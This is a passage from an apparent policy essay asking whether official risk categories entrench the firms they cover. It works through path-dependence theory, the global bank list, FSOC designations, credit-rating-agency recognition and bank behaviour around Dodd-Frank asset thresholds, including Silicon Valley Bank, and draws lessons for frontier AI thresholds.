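The chance of drawing red starts at 1/2. If the first ball is red, the chance rises to 2/3, and after three reds in a row it is 4/5. Later draws matter much less. In an urn with 500 balls of each colour, one more red raises the chance from 50% to only about 50.05%. The mixture therefore settles, but it can settle almost anywhere from nearly all red to nearly all black. Someone who saw only a full urn of mostly red balls might look for a reason why red was better, but there would be none.

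Pierson takes four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies. Large set-up costs encourage people to stick with what they have already paid for. People also get better at using it with practice. Many things are more useful when others use them too. A car, for example, is more useful when enough people drive to support roads and filling stations. Finally, people try to back the option they expect to win, which helps it win. Institutions have the same features. The economist Douglass North, on whom Pierson draws, remarked that where institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Similarly, a compute-reporting rule would lead lawyers, auditors and officials to develop skills that would lose value if legislators chose a different measure.

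Pierson argues that course corrections are harder in politics than in business. An inefficient firm can lose its customers to a better one, but a government agency seldom has a rival. Politicians have no equivalent of prices to show when a policy is failing, and it is often unclear which part of a failing policy to fix. The political harm from a change also comes now, while the benefits may arrive after they have left office. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, refused to spend political capital on a problem with pension finances that would fall to someone else in 2010. Legislators often deliberately make their rules hard to repeal, because they expect their opponents to hold power one day.

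Power can also reinforce an early advantage. A group with authority over the rules can change them in its favour, which gives it more authority to change them again. Anderljung and colleagues worried about a version of this, in which regulators come to depend on the AI companies they license.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have challenged the theory. In a critique that Pierson discusses, they argue that a bad path matters only if somebody could have chosen a better one at the time. They say markets rarely leave such mistakes in place, because investors can profit from backing whatever is better in the long run. Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for some business decisions, but he thinks it has little force in politics, because nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital to build one. Critics also deny that the losing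 technology was superior in many of the famous examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard.

Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the concept has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can find or claim increasing returns. A convincing case that a rule is path dependent therefore has to identify what makes the rule hard to replace and show that this obstacle has become stronger, rather than just note that the rule is old.

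Some parts of a rule are also much easier to change than others. American officials repeatedly raised the speed threshold in their export controls on computers, and everyone could keep using the same methods and expertise. Choosing a new measure would have made some of that knowledge and those methods useless, which may be why the officials never replaced speed as the measure.

### When categories collapse, and when they are simply right

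Looping can also destroy a category. After psychiatrists renamed multiple personality "dissociative identity disorder" and stopped expecting patients to arrive with a set of distinct personalities, patients stopped doing so. Hacking also gives the example of "hip" and "square". People at risk of being called square tried to be hip, so the hip moved on to something else, and both labels wore out. According to *Much Ado About Things*, a 2021 conference abstract on his work, Hacking insisted that kinds formed by looping are inherently unstable. If so, looping entrenches a category only when members change in ways that keep them inside it.

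Institutions also revise categories deliberately. Health officials have revised the ICD roughly every ten years since the 1890s. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness after lobbying by gay and lesbian campaigners. In October 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics, including the census. Bowker and Star, who describe these changes, conclude that classifications are "never locked in for all time".

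Bowker and Star conservatively estimate the cost of the census change at several million dollars. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington for the change, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it because they feared losing distinctions that policies relied on. Revising a category seems to require either a regular schedule, like the ICD's, or an organised group willing to fight for the change.

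A government can also order everybody to switch at once, which no market can do. Britain moved to metric units this way. Pierson considers this a modest example because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time. He is much less sure that governments would force a change when switching costs are high.

Finally, a category may last because it is still accurate. Pierson cites research by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Forty of them dated from before 1900. Of those, 19 stayed above the mark for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when she wrote. Pierson sees this as strong evidence that organisations reinforce themselves. But the ten might also have survived because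 they kept offering what members wanted, and we cannot tell from membership figures alone which explanation is right. An AI company that is still in the top category after ten years may likewise be there because it kept building the most capable models.

### Three tests for entrenchment

Three questions help to distinguish an entrenched category from an accurate one, in banking and in British industry as well as in AI.

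| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Persistence:** does the status remain after the facts behind it change? | A firm shrinks or falls behind and keeps its status for years | Firms lose the status soon after the facts change, or the facts have not changed |
| **Feedback:** does the label alter the firm so that it keeps qualifying? | Designated firms gain more of what the criteria measure than similar firms just outside | Firms on either side of the line develop alike, or designated firms shrink to escape |
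| **Displacement:** does attention leave those without the label? | Inspections of outsiders fall once the line exists, and problems there take longer to surface | Attention to outsiders holds steady or rises |

Testing whether a designation has outlasted its reasons requires knowing when the facts changed and when the status changed. A short delay is weak evidence of persistence, since a regulator that reviews its list once a year will always be somewhat behind. The test applies to the criteria as well as to the listed firms, because every firm can be correctly classified under a rule that no longer tracks risk.

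Officials' actions are better evidence of whether a category is still in use than the text of the law, which can mislead in either direction. Bowker and Star recall that early nineteenth-century England had a huge number of capital crimes, including stealing a loaf of bread. Few juries would impose such penalties, and executions fell sharply even as the penal code became harsher. A designation could similarly remain on the books after officials have stopped acting on it, or lapse while they keep treating the same firms as special.

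Feedback from the label to a firm's growth is hard to establish, mainly because designated firms are usually large and growing already. If they continue to grow, the label may have had nothing to do with it. The best comparison is with firms that just missed the threshold, although this works poorly if some of them stayed below it on purpose.

Comparing counts over time also requires a fixed definition. Early surveys found about 4.5 autistic children per 10,000, and by Hacking's 2006 lecture some estimates were as high as 60. Researchers disagreed over whether autism had become more common or experts had widened the definition and become better at spotting it. There was no such dispute about obesity, because the number of obese people had risen under any definition. If the number of frontier developers grows, a change in how regulators count them may likewise be part of the reason.

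Displacement is the hardest to test, because a lack of attention leaves few records. Much of what nurses did, for example, never appeared in medical records, and hospitals included it in the price of the room. Researchers at the University of Iowa therefore could not rely on those records to classify nurses' work. They drafted a list, refined it through a large network of nursing researchers, and checked it with surveys and focus groups, arriving at 336 distinct tasks. Someone looking for neglected AI developers would also need sources other than the regulator's files, such as outside researchers, victims of incidents or former employees.

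A category reduces scrutiny of the firms outside it only if they get less than they would have without the category. Showing that they get less than designated firms is not enough, because the category is meant to create that difference. If a legislature creates a new office with new staff to monitor the largest developers, smaller developers may receive no visits and still have lost no scrutiny.

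## Did being named systemically important entrench financial firms?

Financial regulators have much more experience than AI regulators with official lists of companies that could do widespread harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments set up schemes to identify firms whose failure could damage the whole economy, and two have run long enough to test. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, has named the most important global banks every year since 2011, mostly by applying a formula. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can designate nonbank financial companies by voting on them one at a time.

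### How the global bank list works

The FSB selects its list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, using a scoring method from the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors. The method has five categories, each worth a fifth of the score: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, cross-border business, and substitutability, or how hard it would be for other firms to take over services such as processing payments. Thirteen indicators feed into these categories, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

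For each indicator, supervisors work out the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample)

They combine the indicators within each category and then average the five categories. Suppose a bank has 2% of the sample's total for size, 1% for links, 1.5% for complexity, 2.5% for cross-border business and 3% for substitutability. Its score is

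(200 + 100 + 150 + 250 + 300) ÷ 5 = 200

A score of 130 puts a bank on the list, and supervisors can also add one on their own judgement. The score determines the bank's "bucket", which sets how much extra capital it must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for how risky they are). The Chinese business outlet 第一财经, in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), reports which banks are in each bucket on the November 2026 list.

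| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | 5 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16 |

The bank in the example falls into bucket 1. If its score rose to 230, it would need additional capital equal to 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $5 billion if those assets total $1 trillion. G-SIBs must also have enough long-term debt and other funds to absorb losses if they fail, so that taxpayers do not have to.

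The scores are shares of a total, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, every score would stay the same. A bank can leave the list by growing more slowly than its rivals, but an AI model that exceeds a fixed compute threshold stays above it no matter how far the rest of the field advances.

### Who has joined and left since 2011

The first list had 29 banks and so does the list for 2026. In between, the FSB made nine additions and nine removals.

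| Year | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | BBVA, Standard Chartered | Commerzbank, Dexia, Lloyds |
| 2013 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China | None |
| 2014 | Agricultural Bank of China | None |
| 2015 | China Construction Bank | BBVA |
| 2017 | Royal Bank of Canada | BPCE |
| 2018 | BPCE | Nordea, Royal Bank of Scotland |
| 2019 | Toronto-Dominion | None |
| 2023 | Bank of Communications | Credit Suisse, UniCredit |

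The seven other updates, including those of 2024, 2025 and 2026, did not add or remove any banks. Of the original 29 banks, 22 are on the list today, including BPCE, which left for a year and then returned. On average, about 2% of listed banks left each year.

Such low turnover looks like entrenchment, but it could also mean that the list is accurate, since most of these banks are still enormous. The banks that shrank are a better test. Royal Bank of Scotland, which the British government rescued in 2008, shrank over the next decade, dropping from bucket 2 to bucket 1 in 2015 and leaving the list in 2018. Deutsche Bank was in bucket 4 in 2012 and is in bucket 1 now. Dexia left in 2012, while governments were winding it up, and Credit Suisse left in the year UBS bought it.

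Banks also move between buckets in both directions from year to year. In 2026, BNP Paribas's surcharge rose to 2% and the Japanese bank MUFG's fell to 1% (Walker 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*). According to 第一财经, the FSB attributed the 2026 moves mainly to changes in the banks' own business, with complexity having the largest effect on scores.

The 2025 list used data from the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025), and the resulting surcharges apply from January 2027. A bank that shrinks therefore keeps its old surcharge for about two years. This delay is long but fixed, and it does not make the bank's status self-sustaining.

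The criteria have changed much less than the membership. In its 2018 review of the method, the Basel Committee added one indicator, for trading volume, and adjusted a few others, but it kept the five categories, their equal weights and the cut-off of 130. American officials similarly kept speed as the measure in their export controls on computers. The annual update only applies the formula to new data, so it would not show whether the five categories had stopped tracking systemic risk.

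### Four companies that FSOC named and released

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets FSOC designate a non-bank if the company's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury secretary (FSOC, Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then supervises the company and sets special standards for it.

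The council has used this power on only four companies, according to Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023), and none of them is still designated.

| Company | Designated | Released | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company shrank |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
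| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

In April 2015 the manufacturer General Electric announced that it would sell most of its finance arm, GE Capital, and try to get its designation as systemically important removed. By the time the Financial Stability Oversight Council removed the designation, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half, relied less on short-term borrowing and no longer owned a US bank. These were roughly the changes regulators would hope for. But General Electric's shareholders had other reasons to want a smaller finance arm, so the designation was probably only part of the cause.

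The insurer MetLife challenged its designation in court. In *MetLife v. FSOC*, the federal judge Rosemary Collyer found that the council had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council instead assumed that MetLife would be in distress and considered only the consequences, without explaining the change. It also assumed that MetLife's failure would cause large losses elsewhere without estimating them, and refused to consider the cost of designation. Collyer thought this cost was relevant to the risk because spending billions on compliance could weaken the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018. MetLife had meanwhile decided to split off much of its American life insurance business, partly because of the capital rules it expected.

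The facts had changed less for the other two. AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008, had shrunk from more than $1 trillion in assets before the crisis, but mostly before its designation. It had about $550 billion when FSOC named it and about $500 billion when the council released it, by six votes to three. Prudential grew from about $700 billion to more than $800 billion. FSOC justified releasing it partly with a new analysis of how its troubles would spread and partly with improvements in state supervision. Total assets are a crude measure of risk, so the council may have been right. But the administration that took office in 2017 was also much less keen on designating firms than its predecessor.

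On the persistence test, these four cases point away from entrenchment. None of the companies stayed designated for much more than five years, and the council released Prudential even though it had become larger. This happened even though the law should have favoured entrenchment. Release takes the same two-thirds vote as designation, so a divided council leaves a company designated.

### A category without members

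FSOC can still designate companies, but none has been under designation since Prudential's release. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that FSOC's designations committee never met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company to consider and that two other committees were monitoring risks in the meantime. The inspectors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

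Successive administrations have also rewritten the council's guidance. Under the 2019 version, from President Trump's first term, the council was to look first for risky activities across the financial system and single out a company only if that approach failed. It also had to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into distress, two things Collyer had criticised the council for neglecting. The Biden administration dropped those requirements in 2023. In March 2026 the council proposed restoring them.

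The 2026 proposal would also set a higher threshold for what counts as a threat. Under the 2023 approach, events only had to be capable of "substantially impair[ing]" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The council would instead look for damage to the financial system severe enough to seriously harm the wider economy. Before designating a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to remove the danger. The law firm Debevoise, in *Back to the Future* (2026), concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. In July the council was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its September meeting it voted only on its budget and some minutes, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

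People disagree about whether an unused designation power is a problem. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sits on the council, called the whole idea of designation misguided in a speech that the CLS Blue Sky Blog published as *SEC Chair Speaks on Potential Revisions to FSOC’s Non-Bank Designation Guidance* (2025). He feared that an activist council could use designation against companies it disliked. The campaign group Public Citizen and its allies reply in *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the proposal would make it harder to designate firms that do endanger the system. Business groups complained in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) that every administration since 2010 had significantly altered the guidance.

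Whether or not designation entrenched financial firms, the history suggests that designating companies one at a time is easily undone when designation is costly to them. Each company has a strong reason and enough money to fight it, and a new administration can stop using the power without repealing it. The banks on the FSB's list are much harder to release as a favour, because supervisors in many countries apply the same published method to all of them.

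### Does the label make borrowing cheaper?

A bank might still benefit from being on the list. Lenders will accept lower interest from a bank they believe the government would rescue, and designation could strengthen that belief. Economists call the resulting saving an implicit subsidy. It would help designated banks grow, which would keep them on the list.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the benefits and costs of designation. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose 40% of their money if it did. They need about 0.4% in extra interest to cover that risk, but only 0.2% if they think there is a 50% chance that the government would repay them in full. On $500 billion of debt, that difference saves the bank $1 billion a year. A 1% surcharge on $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets requires $10 billion more capital, which costs the bank $800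 million a year if capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than debt.

In this example, the bank gains only if the label itself raised the perceived chance of rescue by more than 40 percentage points, from below 10% to 50%. That is unlikely, because investors had reason to expect rescues long before 2011. In 1984, for example, the US government decided not to let any of the country's 11 largest banks fail, according to *The Impact of the Designation of G-SIBs*. If the label raised the perceived chance of rescue from 50% to 60%, it would save the bank only $200 million a year, a quarter of what the surcharge costs.

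Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, tried to separate these effects using share prices. They studied how the 300 largest banks from 52 countries were affected by 12 announcements made between 2008 and 2011, some about the new rules and some about which banks would face them. Such studies compare a share's movement around an announcement with its expected movement given the rest of the market. The new rules lowered the value of the banks they covered, but officially naming those banks partly offset the loss. The paper's explanation is that naming the banks removed doubt about which ones had a government guarantee.

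Some details support this explanation. SFI's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015), a summary for practitioners, reports that banks with more government ownership gained less from being named. That makes sense if investors already expected governments to rescue banks they partly owned. Banks with higher surcharges also gained less, which suggests investors weighed the benefit against the cost.

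A promise of rescue should be worth more from a government with sound finances, but the study found no clear relationship with the credit rating of a bank's home country. The paper suggests that investors may have expected European rescue funds to step in where a national government could not. That explanation is plausible for the euro area but not for most of the 52 countries.

Share prices around a few announcements also cannot show whether an advantage lasts, because investors can change their minds quickly. *On Becoming an O-SII (“Other Systemically Important Institution”)* found that when the European Banking Authority published a separate list of these institutions, the listed banks' shares fell at first, apparently because investors expected tighter regulation. Within a few days investors took a more favourable view, which the paper attributes to the banks' too-big-to-fail status.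 The cost of insuring the banks' debt against default rose and then fell.

The main long-run evidence is the FSB's evaluation of its own reforms (2021). It concluded that the reforms had reduced both systemic risk and moral hazard, which is the temptation to take risks when someone else will bear the losses. It found no material side effects, but some gaps that governments still had to close. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, examined the funding figures from the evaluation's draft version. Implicit subsidies to global banks had fallen since the reforms in Europe and the United States but not in Asia, and the overall fall only returned them to about their level before the crisis. The regional difference matches the view of credit rating agencies that European and American governments have more credible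 plans for letting a large bank fail.

The economist Martin Hellwig argues in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2021) that the FSB's draft was too favourable and that some banks are still too big to fail. One of his criticisms is that the draft overlooks how much extra capital would help in a crisis, when banks with thin capital have to sell assets and cut lending after a loss.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the label. The reforms introduced the list, the surcharges and the new plans for failing banks at about the same time, so subsidies could have fallen because the other measures outweighed an advantage from being named. The regional comparison also used large non-financial companies as its benchmark, and these differ from banks in many ways.

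The banks' growth is more direct evidence about feedback. Compared with large banks off the list, the less profitable G-SIBs became less systemically important after designation, while the more profitable ones became slightly more so. The reductions outweighed the increases. If the label had made it cheaper to grow, the less profitable banks should have wanted to grow too. The surcharge seems to have cost them more than the label was worth.

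### A label that sheltered the firms that held it

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. American regulators began relying on their ratings in the 1930s to keep banks away from risky bonds. When the SEC wanted to use ratings in its capital rules for securities firms in 1975, it had to decide whose ratings would count, because otherwise an agency could have sold top grades to anyone who wanted them. It created the status of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and immediately gave it to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

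The economist Lawrence White describes in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) how other financial regulators then adopted the same status for their own rules, which made it more valuable. Over the next 25 years the SEC admitted only four more agencies and never set clear criteria for admission. Mergers reduced the number to the original three by the end of 2000. A new agency had to be widely recognised to get the status, but investors had little use for ratings that regulators would not count.

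Congress passed a reform in 2006 that gave the SEC explicit criteria and a deadline for deciding on applications. The number of recognised agencies had risen to five by then and reached ten by 2008. But the SEC repeatedly found in its later annual reports that the three original firms accounted for more than 90% of outstanding ratings.

The status explains only part of this. Moody's and Standard & Poor's were well known long before 1975, and White notes that reputation and economies of scale favour large agencies anyway. Investors also find ratings more useful when they can compare them across many bonds. Still, the status kept out potential competitors for a generation while the incumbents built up those advantages. That head start was hard to undo, which fits Pierson's account of path dependence.

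### Burdens and certificates

The rating agencies and the non-banks differed mainly in what the label did for them. Designation by FSOC put a company under a second supervisor and brought it little commercial benefit, so MetLife sued to have its designation removed. Rating agencies applied for SEC recognition because it gave them customers whom unrecognised rivals could not serve. A label that mainly burdens firms encourages them to shrink, fight it or stay just below the threshold. Entrenchment is much more likely when a label mainly certifies firms, because those that hold it have a reason to defend it and keep newcomers out.

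By Venable's count, FSOC has also designated eight firms that run payment and clearing systems. They face extra supervision, but the law also lets them hold accounts at the Federal Reserve, a safe place for the money that passes through them. These firms have kept their designation since 2012, which could be because of this benefit or because of their central role in financial markets.

The frontier AI categories in California, New York and Illinois are currently mostly burdens. They do not give a developer customers or any right that its competitors lack. That could change without any amendment to the laws. The SEC's status for credit rating agencies began as a definition in one capital rule and became valuable as other regulators referred to it. If government buyers or insurers began to require developers to have audited frontier status, the category would start to work as a certificate.

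A licensing requirement, such as the one proposed in the MONITOR Act, would entrench licensed developers from the start, because a licence would be costly to get and valuable to hold. If the regulator left its criteria as vague as the SEC's were before 2006, established developers would have the same advantage the three rating agencies had.

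## How did banks behave near the thresholds, and what was missed below them?

The asset thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 are the bank rules that most resemble a compute threshold. An American bank whose total assets exceed one of them faces stricter rules without a council having to vote first. Banks report their assets every quarter, so economists can check whether they kept their assets down to avoid the rules. What regulators miss below a threshold is harder to see, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gave economists a case to study.

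### Waiting below $10 billion

A bank that grows past $10 billion gets an additional regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose manual for examiners was 924 pages in 2016. The law also caps the fees such a bank can charge shops for debit card payments at about half the earlier average. The original Act also required it to run annual stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a bad recession. At $50 billion, the Act added tougher capital and liquidity rules and required a plan for winding the bank up.

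If banks avoid a threshold, an unusual number of them should sit just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016) looked for it among banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, over roughly five years on either side of the Act. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it. There was no such shift in the $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion ranges. Banks just below the threshold also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for the next year, with the rate falling from 15% (25 of 167 observations) to 7% (16 of 217).

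A more formal test gives the same result. *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit* (Dhasmana, 2026) checked for a sudden drop in the number of banks at exactly $10 billion. It found no sign of a drop in 2006–2009 (p = 0.7) but a clear drop in 2012–2019 (p = 0.0002).

Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the amount of bunching to work out what the rules cost. A bank that would like to be slightly larger than the threshold does better by staying below it, while a bank that would like to be much larger does better by crossing it and paying for compliance. Somewhere between them is a bank that is indifferent. If T is the threshold and M is the size this bank would choose without the rules, the cost of the rules as a share of its profits is

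τ ≈ 1 − (1 + x) × e^(−x), where x = ln(M ÷ T)

The estimated cost at $10 billion is 0.41% of annual profits, which puts M at about $11 billion. A bank loses very little profit by being slightly smaller than its ideal size, so even a small cost can keep a bank below the line when it would otherwise be up to 10% above it. The further cost at $50 billion is 0.11% of profits, which puts M there at about $52.4 billion.

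For a bank with $50 billion in assets and average profits, the two costs total $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates are usually much larger, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate them to win lighter rules. The researchers found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no regulations take effect, so a preference for round numbers does not explain the bunching at regulatory thresholds.

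It is less clear whether customers paid more as a result. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and loans more slowly and charged higher rates on commercial loans. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found slower growth below $10 billion, but mainly in deposits and investments, and found no change in lending rates. They point out that Bouwman and colleagues studied only syndicated loans, which several banks make together and which come mostly from the largest banks. Dhasmana found higher rates on government-backed loans to small businesses, but from banks just above the threshold.

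### Crossing by merger

Most of the banks that waited below $10 billion did not stay there. Ballew and colleagues found that of the 93 banks that had grown to at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, then often crossed it by buying another bank.

Allison Nicoletti told Knowledge at Wharton that much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a bank that has to pay it would rather spread it over a much larger business. A bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion takes on the whole cost and gains almost no income to cover it. In *Bright Lines*, Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018) report that, compared with similar banks before the Act, banks approaching the $10 billion threshold were more likely to make an acquisition, paid more for it and chose bigger targets. The later paper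 adds that the targets were also riskier.

Marsh and Jacobs (2026), in *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?*, followed banks that had less than $10 billion in assets in 2010. By the end of 2024, 61 of them had passed $10 billion, and four of those had also passed $50 billion. The median bank among the other 57 grew by 9.9% a year, or 4.6% without mergers. The median bank that stayed below $10 billion grew by 4.9% a year, or 4.3% without mergers. This comparison cannot show that the threshold caused the mergers, because banks that buy others are more likely to cross any threshold. The comparison with similar banks before the Act is better evidence.

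The mergers make it less clear that bunching is a benefit. Liberty Street Economics suggests that rules that discourage growth might help limit systemic risk, because that risk can increase with size. But if a threshold leads a bank to stay at $9.9 billion and then to buy a large, risky rival, the system may end up with bigger banks than it would otherwise have had.

Inflation also pushes banks over thresholds that are fixed in dollars. American prices rose by about 40% between 2010 and 2024, so a bank with $10 billion in assets in 2024 was about as large in real terms as one with $7 billion in 2010. In February 2026 the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) urged regulators to adjust the thresholds for large banks and then index them.

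### Smaller at the end of the year

Banks can also use window dressing, which means changing their figures only around the date when regulators collect them. The scores used for the global list of systemically important banks are an obvious target because they rely on year-end data.

A hypothetical bank with a score of 235 would be just above 230, the score at which its capital surcharge rises from 1% to 1.5%. Complexity makes up a fifth of the score, and if the bank has 3% of the sample's total in that category, it gets 300 points there. Cutting the relevant activities by 10% in late December would reduce those 300 points to about 270 and lower the overall score by six, to 229. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it would then need $5 billion less capital, and it could resume the activities in January.

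Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) raised this possibility in a European Central Bank bulletin, in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* Their later paper, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022), found that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end and that this lowers their capital requirements. The reductions were larger at banks that had more to gain and at those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. Trading can slow down in late December for other reasons, but a general slowdown would not be concentrated among the banks with the strongest incentive.

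Naylor et al. (2024) point out that window dressing at a few banks can also change the capital requirements of every other bank, because the scores are relative. If year-end cuts elsewhere lowered every total by 1%, the score of a bank that changed nothing would rise from 228 to just over 230, and the bank would have to hold more capital.

The Basel Committee's research attributed about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, and the adjustments were especially large in derivatives. In 2024 the committee proposed replacing year-end figures with averages. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee considered month-end, quarter-end and daily figures and preferred daily ones. A ten-day cut of 10% lowers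 a daily average for the year by less than 0.3%. With month-end figures, a bank could make the same cut for a day or two each month and get nearly the full benefit.

The Federal Reserve made a similar proposal for American banks in March 2026. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would average some of the indicators and reduce the sudden jumps in the surcharge. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, asked the Federal Reserve to average derivatives no more often than monthly. Neither the Basel proposal nor the American one was final in June 2026.

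### What happened when Congress moved the line

In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter regulation of large banks from $50 billion to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve keep some of the rules for banks above $100 billion, and in 2019 regulators replaced the single $50 billion line with four categories:

| Category | Total assets | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| IV | $100 billion to $250 billion | Stress test by the regulator every two years; some liquidity rules |
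| III | $250 billion to $700 billion | Annual stress test by the regulator; tighter liquidity rules |
| II | Over $700 billion | Stricter liquidity rules; capital must reflect paper losses on bonds that the bank may sell |
| I | Any American bank on the global list | Capital surcharge; extra funds to absorb losses |

The categories also take account of other risks, such as short-term funding, but size matters most for most banks.

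This change was a useful test of whether the rules cause bunching. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared bank sizes before and after it, using data from 2016 to 2023. Under the old rules, around 75% of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. After regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, the bunching there eased and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion, where the rules tighten less.

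Bunching that moves when the threshold moves is hard to explain except as avoidance, but the numbers are small. Five banks grew past $100 billion under the new framework and four before it, and pandemic deposits and inflation were pushing up bank assets at the time. Avoidance seems to have continued since. In August 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) counted six regional banks just below $100 billion and five that were less than $50 billion below the $250 billion threshold.

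### How Silicon Valley Bank grew between the lines

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mostly served technology start-ups and their investors. In 2015, when it had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the $50 billion threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little systemic risk. Congress raised the threshold in 2018.

SVB's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as start-ups deposited money raised from investors. The bank put much of it into long-dated government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold to raise cash. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. It had reported about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022.

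The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct that April, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review first blamed the bank's managers, who had failed to control basic risks. It also found three faults in the oversight:

- **Lighter rules.** Under the old framework SVB would have had to meet the full liquidity requirement, which obliges a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for a month of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022.
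- **Slow phase-in.** SVB passed $100 billion in 2021, but long transition periods meant that its first stress test by the Federal Reserve was not due until 2024.
- **Weak supervision.** Supervisors did not appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. When they did find problems, they did not make it fix them quickly. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

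Defenders of the 2018 changes reply that the stricter rules would not have caught the main problem. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it wrote the 2019 rules, denied that those rules caused SVB's failure. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenarios in 2022 and early 2023 assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The liquidity requirement counts long-dated government bonds as easily sold, so SVB could have met it and still had much of the same interest-rate risk.

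Even the capital rule for the largest banks would have counted only part of SVB's losses on its bonds. The rule covers bonds that a bank may sell, but SVB had classified most of its bonds as ones it would hold until they matured. At the end of 2022, its paper losses on those were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its entire equity.

The defenders are probably right about the stress tests, at least with the scenarios then in use. Their argument is weaker on liquidity, since a bank that had to report a shortfall would have come under pressure to act months before the run. They don't address the supervisors' slowness. SVB's failure is therefore poor evidence that a $50 billion threshold would have saved the bank. It better supports the view that asset size was the wrong thing to measure, because total assets don't show whether a bank combines long-dated bonds with deposits that customers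 can withdraw in a day, which is what put SVB in danger.

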